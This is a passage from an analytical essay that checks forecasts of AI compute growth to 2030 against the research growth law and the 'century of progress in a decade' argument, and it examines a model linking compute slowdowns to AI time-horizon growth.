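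The lead times look about right. Epoch AI now finds that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about 2.1 years to build, at the short end of the range in the table, so companies that want such a site in 2028 have to start it by the end of 2026. Some delays already show up in company accounts. Fitzgerald notes that Microsoft cut its planned 2026 spending by $5 billion, to $170 billion, because outside suppliers were late with new capacity. New chip factories take the longest, and a laboratory can't shorten that wait by renting from someone else, because every laboratory depends on the same few manufacturers.

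### The AI 2027 compute forecast

*AI 2027*, one of the best-known scenarios of fast AI progress, assumed that physical compute would grow far less than tenfold a year. In the scenario, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, AI systems take over AI research during 2027 and far surpass human researchers by the end of that year. In a supplement called *Compute Forecast*, Dean (2025) expected the world's stock of AI compute to grow 2.25x a year, from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million in December 2027. On a logarithmic scale, that is 35% of the rate of tenfold annual growth.

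Dean got this figure by multiplying two annual growth factors, 1.35x for chip efficiency per unit area of silicon and 1.65x for the total chip area produced. The leading company also raises its share of the world's compute about 1.5x a year, from around 5% to as much as 20%. Its compute therefore grows 3.4x a year, which is 53% of the tenfold rate on a log scale.

| Quantity | Dean's forecast | What has happened since |
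|---|---|---|
| World stock, end of 2025 | 18 million H100-equivalents | about 20 million sold, 12–16 million operating |
| World stock, end of 2026 | 40 million | about 53 million sold, if sales grow 2.5x in 2026 |
| Leading company's compute, 2025 average | 1 million | OpenAI grew from 0.4 to 1.7 million during the year |
| Leading company's compute costs, 2026 | $40 billion | OpenAI committed about $50 billion |
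| Leading company's power, end of 2027 | about 10 GW | OpenAI plans for "low double-digit" GW in 2027 |

Dean's forecast has held up well, and its errors were mostly underestimates. Dean expected total spending on AI data centres to be $600 billion in 2026, while Epoch AI expected it to approach a yearly rate of $1 trillion, though the two totals may not cover the same things.

Dean's leading company also shifts compute towards research. In 2024 it uses 4% of its compute, about 10,000 H100-equivalents, for experiments. By the end of 2027 it uses 35% of 15 million H100-equivalents. Its experiment compute therefore grows about 500-fold in a little over three years, much faster than its total compute. Real laboratories probably have less room to do this, because final training runs already took only about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024. Dean counts unreleased training runs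 and synthetic data generation separately from experiments, so Dean's breakdown can't be compared directly with the one for OpenAI.

Most of the acceleration in the scenario comes from AI systems that do research themselves. Dean lists a multiplier on the pace of AI research that rises from 4x in early 2027 to 50x in the third quarter, while the company's compute almost doubles. Good agreement on chips is therefore only weak evidence that the rest of the scenario will come true.

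### Chips, memory and power

Dean's estimate of chip production depends on three stages of manufacturing. Factories first etch the circuits onto silicon wafers. The chips then need high-bandwidth memory, which is fast memory made of stacked layers, and advanced packaging to connect the memory to the processor. Dean expected packaging and memory to limit production until 2027. Manufacturers expanded both about 2.5x in 2024, but planned to expand them by only about 1.6x a year after that. Dean assumed they would beat their plans and double raw output, then reduced this to 1.65x because newer designs are harder to make.

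Manufacturers seem to have done better. If efficiency improved at Dean's 1.35x, the recent 2.5x growth in chip sales means chip area production grew about 1.85x a year, and memory and packaging must have roughly kept up. This is indirect evidence, because chips differ in how much memory they need.

Wafers are likely to become the tighter limit later in the decade. In 2023, AI chips used at most 3% of the most advanced production lines at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most AI chips, so production could grow for years by displacing phone and computer chips. Dean estimated that even with production doubling every year, AI chips would need no more than about 40% of those lines by 2027. After that, growth depends on new factories, and he expected growth in chip production to fall from 1.65x to around 1.25x a year.

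The *Compute Forecast* from Europe 2031, a later scenario that builds on Dean's work, is more pessimistic. It estimates that global AI compute is growing around 2.2x a year today, lower than Epoch AI's 2.6x, and projects that growth will slow to 1.25x a year by 2031. The main reason is a shortage of EUV lithography machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest patterns on a chip.

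Electricity is a smaller obstacle at first. AI compute draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, about as much as New York state, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Dean expected it to reach 62 GW by the end of 2027. Of that, 50 GW would be in the United States, about 3.5% of the country's generating capacity.

If chip sales keep growing 2.5x a year for another three years, the world will have about 2.1 billion H100-equivalents at the end of 2030. In Dean's forecast, the power needed for each H100-equivalent, including cooling and other equipment, falls from 1.3 kW in 2023 to 0.55 kW in 2027. If that trend continues, each will need 0.29 kW in 2030, and all of them together will need about 600 GW. That is more than two-fifths of the generating capacity that Dean projected for the United States in 2027. Utilities and data-centre builders would have to add most of it in three years, which is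 about how long it takes to build a single large power plant.

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, from September 2025, argues more confidently that growth in compute, investment and energy can continue to 2030. It names shortages of chips or energy, a shift in investor sentiment, and strict regulation as the most credible reasons for a slowdown.

### What happens when budgets stop growing

Money could run out before chips or electricity do. The online essay *Slowdown After 2028* (Nesov, 2025) estimates how fast training compute would grow once the largest budgets level off. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 24,000 Nvidia A100 chips. Its Abilene site was due to have 400,000 to 500,000 of the much faster Blackwell chips in 2026, with about 160 times the computing power used for GPT-4, which is growth of 3.55x a year.

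The cost of such systems was rising 2.35x a year, from $4–5 billion in 2024 to $22–28 billion for Abilene. On the same trend, a system would cost $140 billion in 2028, which Nesov finds barely plausible, and $770 billion in 2030. He doubts anyone will pay $770 billion unless AI is a transformative commercial success by then.

If budgets stop growing at $140 billion, compute grows only as fast as performance per dollar, which Nesov puts at 1.4x a year. The computing power of the largest training systems would grow about 2,000-fold from 2022 to 2028, then take until about 2050 to grow another 2,000-fold.

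Commenters on the essay objected that much of the cost of a data centre is the chipmaker's profit. One expected Nvidia's margins to mostly disappear by 2030, which would make data centres with its chips 30–60% cheaper. Nesov replied that this would happen only once. Even a 60% cut would save just 2.8 of the 22.5 years. If it came before 2029, the later slowdown would look even sharper.

Another commenter estimated growth from the supply of chips instead of budgets. If the number of chips grew 1.3x a year and their efficiency 1.2x, compute would grow 1.56x a year over the long run. Nesov then allowed for somewhat larger budgets in later decades and moved the date from 2050 to about 2045. In both versions, compute still grows at roughly a third of its recent logarithmic rate. Growth could also be lower than 1.4x a year, because chipmakers with flat sales would have less to spend on developing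 better chips.

The arithmetic is sound, but the date depends on the condition about commercial success, which looks closer to being met than it did in 2025. Anthropic's revenue rose from a yearly rate of about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion in May 2026, according to Epoch AI. A $140 billion system now seems less far-fetched, though a $770 billion system would still cost more than Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together plan to invest in 2026.

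Nesov's 1.4x figure also applies to a single new training system built from scratch at a fixed price. A company's total compute grows faster than that for several years after spending levels off, because the company keeps its old chips and adds better ones.

### Growth from 2027 to 2030

The table below applies these limits from the end of 2026 to the end of 2030. The calculation starts from 53 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2026, assumes performance per dollar improves 1.49x a year, and ignores chips that wear out. The last column assumes that OpenAI and Anthropic together raise their share of the world's compute from about 31% to 80%, which multiplies their annual growth factor by 1.27. They would have about 31% at the end of 2026 if they started the year with 20% and their compute grew 4x while the world's grew 2.6x.

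| Assumption about spending on AI chips | Spending in 2030, relative to 2026 | World compute, yearly growth | OpenAI and Anthropic, yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending more than doubles every year | 22x | 3.1x | 4x |
| Spending keeps growing 70% a year | 8x | 2.5x | 3.2x |
| Chip factories limit growth after 2027, as Dean expected | 2.2x | 2.0x | 2.5x |
| Spending stays at the 2026 level | 1x | 1.7x | 2.2x |
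| Spending halves in 2027 and then stays level | 0.5x | 1.5x | 1.9x |

The first two rows look unlikely unless AI has a large effect on the economy. If total capital spending rose in proportion, the four biggest spenders would invest about $16 trillion in 2030 in the first case and $6 trillion in the second. The third row fits current expectations best. It requires about 50% more spending in 2027, close to Bank of America's upper estimate, and then only 13% more each year. But forecasts of chip supply have recently been too low, so growth between the second and third rows is quite possible. OpenAI's plans for 2027, the first of the four years, are consistent with this. If it has 5–6 GW at the end of 2026, as outside analysts expect, and 12 GW a year later, its compute will grow about threefold in 2027.

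Growth of 2.5x to 3.2x a year at the leading laboratories is 40–50% of the tenfold rate on a logarithmic scale, compared with 60% in 2024 and 2025. The 1.9x in the last row is probably too high, because the laboratories depend on the same investors who would be cutting back and could hardly keep increasing their share.

The slowdown would also be gradual. If spending stayed at its 2026 level, the world's compute would still grow 1.9x in 2027 and about 1.6x in 2030. Growth would be faster in 2027 because the new chips would be added to a smaller existing stock.

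## How fast must research effort grow for a century of technology in a decade?

The leading AI laboratories' compute will probably grow 2.5x to 3.2x a year until 2030, well below tenfold. Whether AI could still drive a century of technological progress in a decade depends on how strongly technology responds to research, which economists model with a standard equation. Research effort here means the thinking that people and AI systems put into research in every field, counted in researchers or their equivalents. Experiments and equipment enter the calculation separately.

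### The research growth law

The equation gives the amount by which technology improves per year:

dA/dt = c × S^λ × A^(1 − β)

A is the level of technology. Economists usually measure it as total factor productivity (TFP), the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. S is research effort and c is a constant. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology, c × S^λ × A^(−β).

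The *duplication exponent* λ measures how much progress speeds up when more researchers work at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. It is lower if they partly repeat each other's work, which economists call "stepping on toes". At a λ of 0.75, a hundred times as many researchers make progress only about 30 times as fast.

The *difficulty exponent* β measures how much harder further progress becomes as technology advances and the easy ideas are "fished out". If β is 0, a constant number of researchers keeps technology growing by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, they add the same absolute amount each year, so the percentage shrinks. If β is higher than 1, even the absolute gains shrink. In a farming example from an essay published by the OECD, constant research effort kept adding the same amount to crop yields, while their growth slowed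 from 1.5% to 1.0% a year. Some economists would call this evidence that ideas are getting harder to find, and others would say that research works as well as ever, but both views correspond to a β of 1 in the growth law.

For technology to keep growing at a constant rate, S^λ has to rise as fast as A^β. This gives the steady-state rule:

growth of A = (λ ÷ β) × growth of S

With a λ of 0.75 and a β of 2.4, research effort that grows 4% a year produces TFP growth of 1.25% a year. The ratio λ ÷ β, here 0.31, is the *returns to research* (r). At this ratio, each doubling of research effort eventually raises the level of technology by about 24%.

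If research effort stops growing, progress slows but doesn't stop. Under the growth law, the growth rate after t years is g ÷ (1 + βgt), where g is the starting rate. A starting rate of 1.25% would halve in 33 years and fall by three-quarters in a century. Technology would improve by 78% over that century, compared with about 250% if research effort had kept growing. A century of flat effort would produce 46 years of ordinary progress.

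### Are ideas getting harder to find?

The main evidence for a large β comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which defines research productivity as the growth rate of technology divided by the number of researchers. The paper finds that research productivity falls in almost every case it examines. Doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

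In the 2017 version of the paper, Bloom and colleagues also estimate how many researchers the whole US economy could pay for, by dividing spending on R&D and other intellectual property by the earnings of highly educated workers. This number has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, or 4.3% a year, while TFP growth has fallen by almost half, so research productivity has dropped by a factor of 41. Research productivity also falls by about 5% a year for crop yields, at a similar rate for cancer and heart disease treatments, and by about 10% a year on average across firms.

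The exponents are less certain than this decline, because different pairs of values fit the same history. If λ is 1, the US data imply a β of 3.1. If λ is 0.75, duplication explains some of the decline and β falls to 2.4. The ratio of λ to β stays near 0.3, because the growth rates of research effort and technology determine it directly.

Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) argue in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* that the decline has little to do with ideas. They matched US patents to data on firms from 1977 to 2021 and studied the step from research spending to patents separately from the step from patents to growth. Patents per dollar of R&D rose over the period. Firms whose stock of patents grew faster also had faster growth in sales per worker, and this link didn't weaken. But growth was held back after 2002 by other influences common to all firms, which might include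 weaker spillovers from one firm's ideas to another's productivity.

Patents are only a subset of ideas, as Fort and colleagues acknowledge, so their results don't establish that β is zero. The results do show that a β calculated from national growth figures can include obstacles unrelated to research, such as regulation or weaker competition, which more research wouldn't necessarily remove.

### Growth of 25x a year

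*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* applies the growth law to a world in which AI systems do research. MacAskill and Moorhouse first estimate how fast the AI workforce could grow. The cost of running a model of a given ability falls about tenfold a year, and the compute available for running models grows about 2.5x a year. Together, these would allow the number of AI researchers of the same ability to grow 25-fold each year.

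MacAskill and Moorhouse's evidence for the tenfold figure is mostly prices. OpenAI charged $20 per million tokens for GPT-3.5 in late 2022, and a little over two years later a better model cost about $0.04. Part of that fall came from cheaper chips, which the growth in compute already includes. They also say that doubling effective training compute roughly halves the cost of running a model. But in a footnote, they use research on the best size for language models to calculate that halving the cost takes a fourfold increase in effective training compute. On that basis, tenfold annual growth in effective training compute would cut running costs only 3.2-fold a year, and the AI workforce would grow 8x instead of 25x.

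On the other hand, the 25x figure leaves out improvements made after the main training phase, and including them might raise it to 75x. It also assumes that developers use all their gains to run more copies of a model, but smarter models might achieve far more than extra copies would.

MacAskill and Moorhouse describe four scenarios rather than assuming that growth continues at 25x. Two cover the decade from 2025, and two cover the decade after AI systems match the combined research effort of people. The rapid and aggressive scenarios include a software feedback loop, in which AI systems help improve AI software faster.

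| Scenario | Training compute | Algorithmic efficiency | Compute for running models | AI research effort, yearly | Over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate, from 2025 | 2.5x | 2x | 2.5x | at least 12x | 10¹¹ |
| Rapid, from 2025 | 2.5x | 8x | 2.5x | at least 50x | 10¹⁷ |
| Conservative, after parity | no growth | 2.5x | 2x | 5x | 10⁷ |
| Aggressive, after parity | 2x | 5x | 2.5x | 25x | 10¹⁴ |

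The conservative scenario matters most for MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument. In it, power shortages have already stopped training runs from growing by the time AI matches human researchers, and there is no feedback loop. AI research effort then grows 5x a year, which is half of today's 25x on a logarithmic scale. They calculate that this would still produce more than 300 years of technological progress in ten years. They say a century of progress in a decade requires total research effort to grow 600-fold or more over that decade, or about one doubling a year.

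### Checking the 600-fold figure

Under the growth law, the level of technology depends only on how much S^λ has accumulated. Ten years of fast growth in research effort therefore produce a century of progress if they accumulate as much S^λ as a hundred years of 4% annual growth.

At a λ of 0.75, for example, a century of 4% annual growth in research effort accumulates 610 times the first year's contribution. Ten years of constant effort would accumulate only 10 times that contribution, so effort has to grow 2.2x a year to reach 610 times in a decade. The table gives the required growth for other values of λ, with effort starting from its present level.

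| Duplication exponent (λ) | Yearly growth needed | Total growth over ten years | Share of the tenfold growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0x | 850x | 29% |
| 0.75 | 2.2x | 2,600x | 34% |
| 0.5 | 2.8x | 25,000x | 44% |
| 0.3 | 4.4x | 2.8 million x | 64% |

The difficulty exponent, β, doesn't appear in the table because it cancels out. A large β makes each improvement harder to find, but equally so on the slow path and the fast one. The dispute between Bloom and colleagues and Fort and colleagues therefore matters for estimating how much technology a century of research produces, but hardly matters for estimating how fast research must grow to compress that century into ten years.

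MacAskill and Moorhouse use a λ of 0.75 and reach a lower total with a simplified calculation. In their footnote, research effort jumps 21.5-fold at once, which makes technology progress ten times as fast, and then grows 40% a year for ten years to keep up that pace. Together, the jump and the growth multiply effort about 620-fold. But ten years of 40% growth multiply effort only 29-fold, while a hundred years of 4% growth multiply it 50-fold. Using 50 instead of 29 raises the total to almost 1,100. Without the sudden jump, the total is 2,600, because effort that rises gradually has to end higher to make up for the slow start.

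These corrections barely change the yearly rate. MacAskill and Moorhouse, who allow for the gradual start, estimate that research effort must double about once a year, and the table gives 1.13 doublings. If AI systems have already doubled total research effort when the decade begins, one doubling a year is almost exactly enough. Their estimate of 300 years of progress also falls. If effort grows 5x a year, the growth law gives about 280 years of progress at a λ of 0.75, 220 years at 0.5 and just under 120 at 0.3.

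The century of progress would also be spread very unevenly over the decade. If research effort grew 2.2x a year, the first five years would bring 22 years' worth of progress, and the last year alone would bring 19. By then technology would be advancing about 20 times as fast as today. Continuing at ten times today's pace would only require research effort to grow about 48% a year, which is equivalent to ten years of 4% growth. Most of the 2,600-fold rise is needed to reach the faster pace.

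The value of λ is therefore the main uncertainty, and the evidence on it is thin. Bloom and colleagues assumed 0.75, and MacAskill and Moorhouse cite research that puts it above 0.5. They also cite Ekerdt and Wu, who argue that about half of the apparent duplication among human researchers is actually a fall in average ability as the profession grows, because the most able people become researchers first. Copies of an AI model don't get worse as their number rises, which would put λ closer to 1.

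λ could also be lower, because copies of the same model have the same knowledge and habits and so might duplicate each other's work more than people do. Fort and colleagues find that when a firm spends 1% more on R&D, its patents rise by 0.26% in the earliest part of their data and 0.48% in the latest. These figures aren't estimates of λ for the whole economy, and they don't show cause and effect. If λ were that low, though, a century of technology in a decade would require research effort to grow 2.8x to 5.3x a year. Only the top of that range exceeds the conservative scenario.

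### How much of a slowdown the argument can survive

MacAskill and Moorhouse write that AI research effort is growing at least 600 times faster than human research effort. They get this by dividing the annual percentage increases, which are 2,400% for AI research effort (25x growth) and 4% for human research effort.

Percentages are misleading for growth this fast. AI research effort multiplies by 25 in a year, which would take about 82 years at 4% annual growth, so on a logarithmic scale it grows about 82 times as fast. The comparison also counts every efficiency gain for AI systems but only the number of people for human researchers, whose computers and instruments improve as well.

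The difference matters for one of their boldest claims, that total research labour would still grow far more rapidly than before if AI progress slowed by a factor of 100. Dividing the logarithmic rate by 100 gives growth of 3.3% a year, which is slower than human research effort grows now. The claim holds only if the percentage is divided by 100 instead, so that growth falls from 2,400% to 24% a year. Even then, a decade that began with AI and human research effort at the same level would produce about 22 years' worth of progress.

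Growth in research effort can slow much less if it is still to deliver a century of technology in a decade. If the AI workforce is growing 25x a year, its logarithmic growth rate could fall to about a quarter of its current level if λ is 0.75, a third if λ is 0.5 and just under half if λ is 0.3. If the workforce is really growing 8x a year, the rate could fall only to about 40%, 50% and 70% of its current level, respectively.

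That is still a comfortable margin for the middle values of λ, and MacAskill and Moorhouse are right that growth well below half of today's rate could be enough. But the parts of the 25x figure could slow together. If better algorithms became harder to find, companies would probably expect less from new models and buy fewer chips. MacAskill and Moorhouse add in the web version of the paper that scaling might start to produce "markedly less and less impressive results".

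### Experiments, equipment and waiting

The calculation so far counts only thinking as research effort. Research also needs laboratories, materials and people to carry out experiments, and running more copies of an AI system doesn't by itself provide more of these.

MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for this by splitting research effort into cognitive work and physical inputs:

research effort = (cognitive work)^γ × (physical inputs)^(1 − γ)

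They set γ at 0.7 because labour accounts for about 70% of R&D spending in the United States. If physical inputs don't grow, the logarithmic growth rate of cognitive work has to be 43% higher to produce the same progress. They round their basic requirement up to 1,000-fold and multiply it by ten as an allowance, which gives 10,000-fold growth over ten years, or 2.5x a year.

With the corrected total, their formula requires research effort to grow 74,000-fold over the decade, or 3.1x a year. The next table shows how the requirement changes if physical inputs matter more than they assume. A γ of 0.5 is also the middle value that Davidson and Houlden use for the role of labour in AI research.

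| Duplication exponent (λ) | Growth of cognitive work needed at γ = 0.7 | At γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6x a year | 3.9x a year |
| 0.75 | 3.1x a year | 4.8x a year |
| 0.5 | 4.3x a year | 7.6x a year |
| 0.3 | 8.3x a year | 20x a year |

Growth of 5x a year, as in the conservative scenario, meets five of these eight requirements, and growth of 25x a year meets all of them. The conservative scenario therefore has a smaller margin than the paper suggests. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare their 10,000-fold requirement with expected growth of ten billion-fold, even if compute stops scaling. But their table gives ten million-fold for the conservative scenario, and the scenario's growth factors multiply to ten million, so the ten billion figure looks like a mistake. Using the table's figure, growth exceeds the 10,000-fold requirement by a factor of a thousand instead of a million.

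The formula can also overestimate progress, because in it enough thinking can make up for any shortage of equipment. In some research, nothing can replace the experiment. If a tenth of the time in a drug project goes to clinical trials that nobody can shorten, even instant thinking would make the project no more than ten times as fast. Running many projects side by side would raise total output, but it wouldn't help where each experiment depends on the result of the last.

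MacAskill and Moorhouse test a version of this worry in another footnote, and credit the point to the economist Phil Trammell. They suppose that researchers run out of work they can do in parallel, so the growth rate of technology rises only with the logarithm of research effort. A ten-million-fold increase in effort would then raise TFP growth from 1.5% to 19.6% a year, about 13 times the present rate. They concede that the case for a century of technology in a decade is no longer clear under this assumption.

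This version is weaker than suggested, because growth would reach 19.6% only at the end of the decade. Growth would average about 10.6% over the ten years, which adds up to 70 years' worth of progress. This version also leaves out the fishing-out effect, which would reduce the total further.

MacAskill and Moorhouse nevertheless think that a century in a decade is more likely than not after AI reaches parity with people, and they give several reasons why physical limits might not prevent it. Overall technological progress is an average across fields, so rapid progress in mathematics, computer science and computational biology could make up for a lack of progress in particle physics. In fields that depend on experiments, AI systems could reanalyse old data, replace some experiments with simulations, and spend the equivalent of millions of years of human work choosing the most useful experiments.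 Companies would also have strong reasons to move people into laboratory work and later to build robots for it.

The appeal to averages is the least convincing of these replies. The paper acknowledges in a footnote that a sector can shrink as a share of the economy when its products become cheap, so rapid progress there may do little for overall productivity. A decade with a century of progress in mathematics but only ten years of progress in medicine would also be very different from what most readers imagine. The argument about better experiments is stronger, because it applies to the fields where the limits are tightest. But it is hard to judge how much difference better experiments would make without knowing how much of today's experimental work is wasted.

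### When the decade would begin

All of these calculations start from parity, the point at which AI systems contribute as much to research as all human researchers. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that the decade they mean does not start in 2025. They add that there could be a fixed delay of a few years before more research leads to more technology.

MacAskill and Moorhouse consider parity likely within two decades. Their evidence in March 2025 was mainly that AI models were improving rapidly on tests of science questions, programming and machine-learning tasks. Such tests have clear goals and give quick feedback, while researchers have to choose their own questions and may wait days for a result. They acknowledge this gap more openly in the web version of the paper than in the original, writing that high scores on science questions don't imply that the models are close to replacing researchers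 with doctorates.

AI researchers are divided on how much AI would speed up technological progress. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) asked them about the argument that, once AI systems do nearly all R&D, a feedback loop could make progress more than ten times as fast within five years. The median respondent gave a 41–60% chance that this argument is broadly correct. The median respondent also gave a 20% chance that technological progress would accelerate dramatically within two years of AI outperforming people at every task, and an 80% chance within thirty years. These answers have hardly changed since 2016. Most respondents therefore seem to expect the acceleration to come, but more slowly than in MacAskill and Moorhouse's scenarios.

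Slower growth in compute would delay the start of such a decade more than it would slow progress once the decade began. If spending on AI chips stayed at its 2026 level, the world's compute would still grow about 1.7x a year to 2030. If AI systems had already reached parity and a constant share of that compute went to research, models would have to become only 1.3x cheaper to run each year for research effort to grow 2.2x a year, or 1.8x cheaper for it to grow 3.1x. Both figures are far below the tenfold fall in cost that MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate, and below the 3.2-fold fall that their footnote implies. Even if compute grew at 1.4x a year, the long-run rate Nesov expects from better chips, the gap left for software to fill would be modest.

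Before parity, by contrast, slower growth means a longer wait. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine starting with 100,000 AI researchers as able as human experts, compared with about ten million human researchers worldwide. The AI workforce would match the human one in less than a year and a half if it grew 25x a year, in almost three years at 5x, and in almost six at 2.2x. These times begin only when a model can do an expert's work, and more copies of a less able model might never be able to do it.

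## If compute growth halves, does AI progress halve?

How long AI systems take to match human researchers depends partly on how closely AI progress follows compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, presents a model in which halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of AI models' time horizons. The only research effort in the model is experiment compute.

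### From compute to time horizons

Whitfill and colleagues assume that a model's time horizon depends only on its effective training compute, so it makes no difference whether a gain comes from better methods or from more FLOP.

To explain where better methods come from, they use the research growth law, with algorithmic efficiency in place of technology and experiment compute in place of researchers. After a period of adjustment, this gives:

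growth of algorithmic efficiency = r × growth of experiment compute

Here r is the returns to research. The equation has no term for people, or for AI systems that do research, because it assumes that chips for experiments are what limits progress. That assumption rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster without more chips. Whitfill and colleagues call the assumption contestable and say they chose it partly for simplicity, though adding human researchers changes their result only slightly.

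They also assume that training and experiments each take a fixed share of a laboratory's R&D compute, so that both grow at the same rate. The growth of the time horizon is then:

growth of time horizon = sensitivity × (1 + r) × growth of R&D compute

Horizon growth is proportional to compute growth only if the horizon's sensitivity to training compute stays constant. Whitfill and colleagues infer that it does because, between 2019 and 2025, the time horizon doubled about every seven months and OpenAI's R&D compute also grew at a roughly steady rate. If both growth rates and r are constant, the sensitivity must be constant too.

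The data on OpenAI's compute are limited. Whitfill and colleagues combined the company's nonprofit tax filings with Epoch AI's estimates of its spending, then converted dollars into FLOP by guessing which chips OpenAI used, what they cost and how heavily it used them. The steady trends in compute and AI progress also can't show that one caused the other, because OpenAI's staff grew over the same years. The claim that compute drives progress comes from the assumptions about how algorithms improve.

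Suppose a laboratory's compute has been growing 4x a year and its models' horizon has been doubling every seven months. Compute growth then falls to 2x a year, halving its logarithmic growth rate. The laboratory's training runs grow more slowly, and so does its compute for experiments, which slows algorithmic progress. If algorithmic efficiency was growing 3.5x a year, as Whitfill and colleagues estimate, it now grows 1.9x a year. Growth in effective compute falls from 14x to 3.7x a year, and the horizon doubles every 14 months. Over four years, the horizon lengthens about 11-fold instead of 116-fold.

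Much of this slowdown comes from the assumption that algorithmic progress depends on experiments. If algorithms kept improving 3.5x a year regardless of compute, effective compute would still grow 7x a year, and the horizon would double every nine and a half months.

The slowdown in algorithmic progress would also take time to appear. In this example, with a duplication exponent of 1, half of it would appear after about seven months. Whitfill and colleagues ignore this delay because it is short compared with the years they forecast.

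### A test on two families of models

If the sensitivity is constant, horizon plotted against compute should form a straight line on logarithmic scales for models trained with the same algorithms but different amounts of compute. Researchers can test this with Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 families, because each includes several sizes of model trained in nearly the same way.

For the Llama models, Whitfill and colleagues measured horizons on METR's own tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does. They estimated the other horizons from scores on other benchmarks. This gave them 30 data points, covering about four orders of magnitude of training compute. They then fitted lines with the same slope but a separate starting level for each combination of model family and benchmark.

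The shared slope explained about 91% of the variation within these groups (R² = 0.906). Perfectly straight, parallel lines would have given an R² of 1. The points flattened out somewhat at the top, perhaps because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same amount of text, which may have been too little for the largest model to make full use of its compute. Whitfill and colleagues adjusted for this by calculating the least compute that could have trained each model equally well, and the R² rose to 0.949.

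Whitfill and colleagues estimate the sensitivity at 0.454, so ten times the training compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long. A curve that bends downwards fits the data slightly better than a straight line, with an R² of 0.972, and would mean that each further doubling of compute adds less. They don't consider the test decisive, since it covers only two families.

The test also doesn't cover the most disputed part of the model, which is whether algorithms improve more slowly when compute for experiments grows more slowly. AI models within a family share the same algorithms, so comparing them can't show this. Both families also date from 2024, before most developers began training their AI models to reason at length.

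### Why harder milestones slip further

To get dates from the model, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's projections of its compute spending up to 2030, as reported by the news site The Information. They assumed that the compute a dollar buys would keep rising at its 2018–2025 rate, and that total compute would keep growing after 2030 at the pace projected for 2029–2030. On these assumptions, OpenAI's compute stays near its past trend until about 2028 and then grows much more slowly.

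In this scenario, AI models reach a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, compared with 2029 if compute follows its past trend. The delay is two years for a one-week horizon, and seven years for a one-month horizon at 80% reliability.

The delay depends on how far away a milestone is when compute growth slows. If the doubling time rises from seven months to 14, each remaining doubling takes seven months longer. A milestone two doublings away is delayed by 14 months, and one six doublings away by three and a half years. A model's horizon is shorter at 80% reliability than at 50%, so it needs more doublings to reach the same length. If the 80% horizon is a quarter as long, it needs two more doublings, which adds another 14 months to the delay.

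Delays would be longer if returns to compute are diminishing. The projection that assumes this has AI reaching one-week tasks at 50% reliability seven years late instead of two.

Whitfill and colleagues describe the scenario as mainly illustrative, and it assumes a severe slowdown. Judging by the rounded dates for one-month tasks, the horizon grows at only a fifth to a third of its former rate after 2028. If compute used to grow 4x a year, that corresponds to compute growth of about 1.3x to 1.6x a year, or roughly what better chips alone would provide. If compute at the leading laboratories instead grows 2.5x to 3.2x a year until 2030, the same rule lengthens a seven-month doubling time to only 8 to 11 months.

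### Faster progress without faster compute growth

Whitfill and colleagues treated horizon growth as constant up to 2025, but newer measurements suggest it sped up. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks. By its estimates, the horizon has doubled every 196 days on average since 2019, but every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024.

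The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) shows a similar change. Epoch AI estimates that it grows 14 points a year for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and 6 for other models. Without separating the two types, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that ECI growth rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year around April 2024. It also found that METR's horizons grew 40% faster after October 2024.

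If AI progress were proportional to compute growth, compute growth would have had to speed up by the same factor as progress did. The last column of the table shows how fast compute would have had to grow to explain each change, assuming it grew 4x a year before the change.

| Measure | Earlier pace | Later pace | Increase in pace | Compute growth needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR horizon, since 2023 | doubling in 196 days | 131 days | 1.5x | 8x a year |
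| METR horizon, since 2024 | doubling in 196 days | 89 days | 2.2x | 22x a year |
| METR horizon, after October 2024 | – | – | 1.4x | 7x a year |
| ECI, after April 2024 | 8.3 points a year | 15.5 points | 1.9x | 13x a year |
| ECI, reasoning models against others | 6 points a year | 14 points | 2.3x | 25x a year |

The first two rows probably understate the change, because the 196-day average includes the later, faster years.

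Compute didn't speed up nearly that much. OpenAI's total capacity grew about 4x a year in 2024 and 2025, and its R&D compute grew only about 2.7x in 2025. Chip sales grew 6x in 2023, and labs might have needed a year or so to turn those chips into better models. But that surge lasted one year, and on a logarithmic scale, 6x a year is only 1.3 times as fast as 4x.

Some of the apparent acceleration may come from how researchers measure progress. On METR's old tasks, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days rather than 89. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated how long the rest would take. It estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with a confidence interval of 170 to 729 minutes.

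A commenter on *METR Time Horizons*, an online post from early 2026, argued that the time horizon at 80% reliability had already returned to its earlier, slower trend after OpenAI released o3 in April 2025. But METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the trends at 50% and 80% reliability as very similar.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) makes a more careful check by fitting eight types of curve to the early data on four measures of AI progress and testing how well each curve predicted later results. Progress sped up on three of the measures: the ECI, METR's horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. On these, separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the other models.

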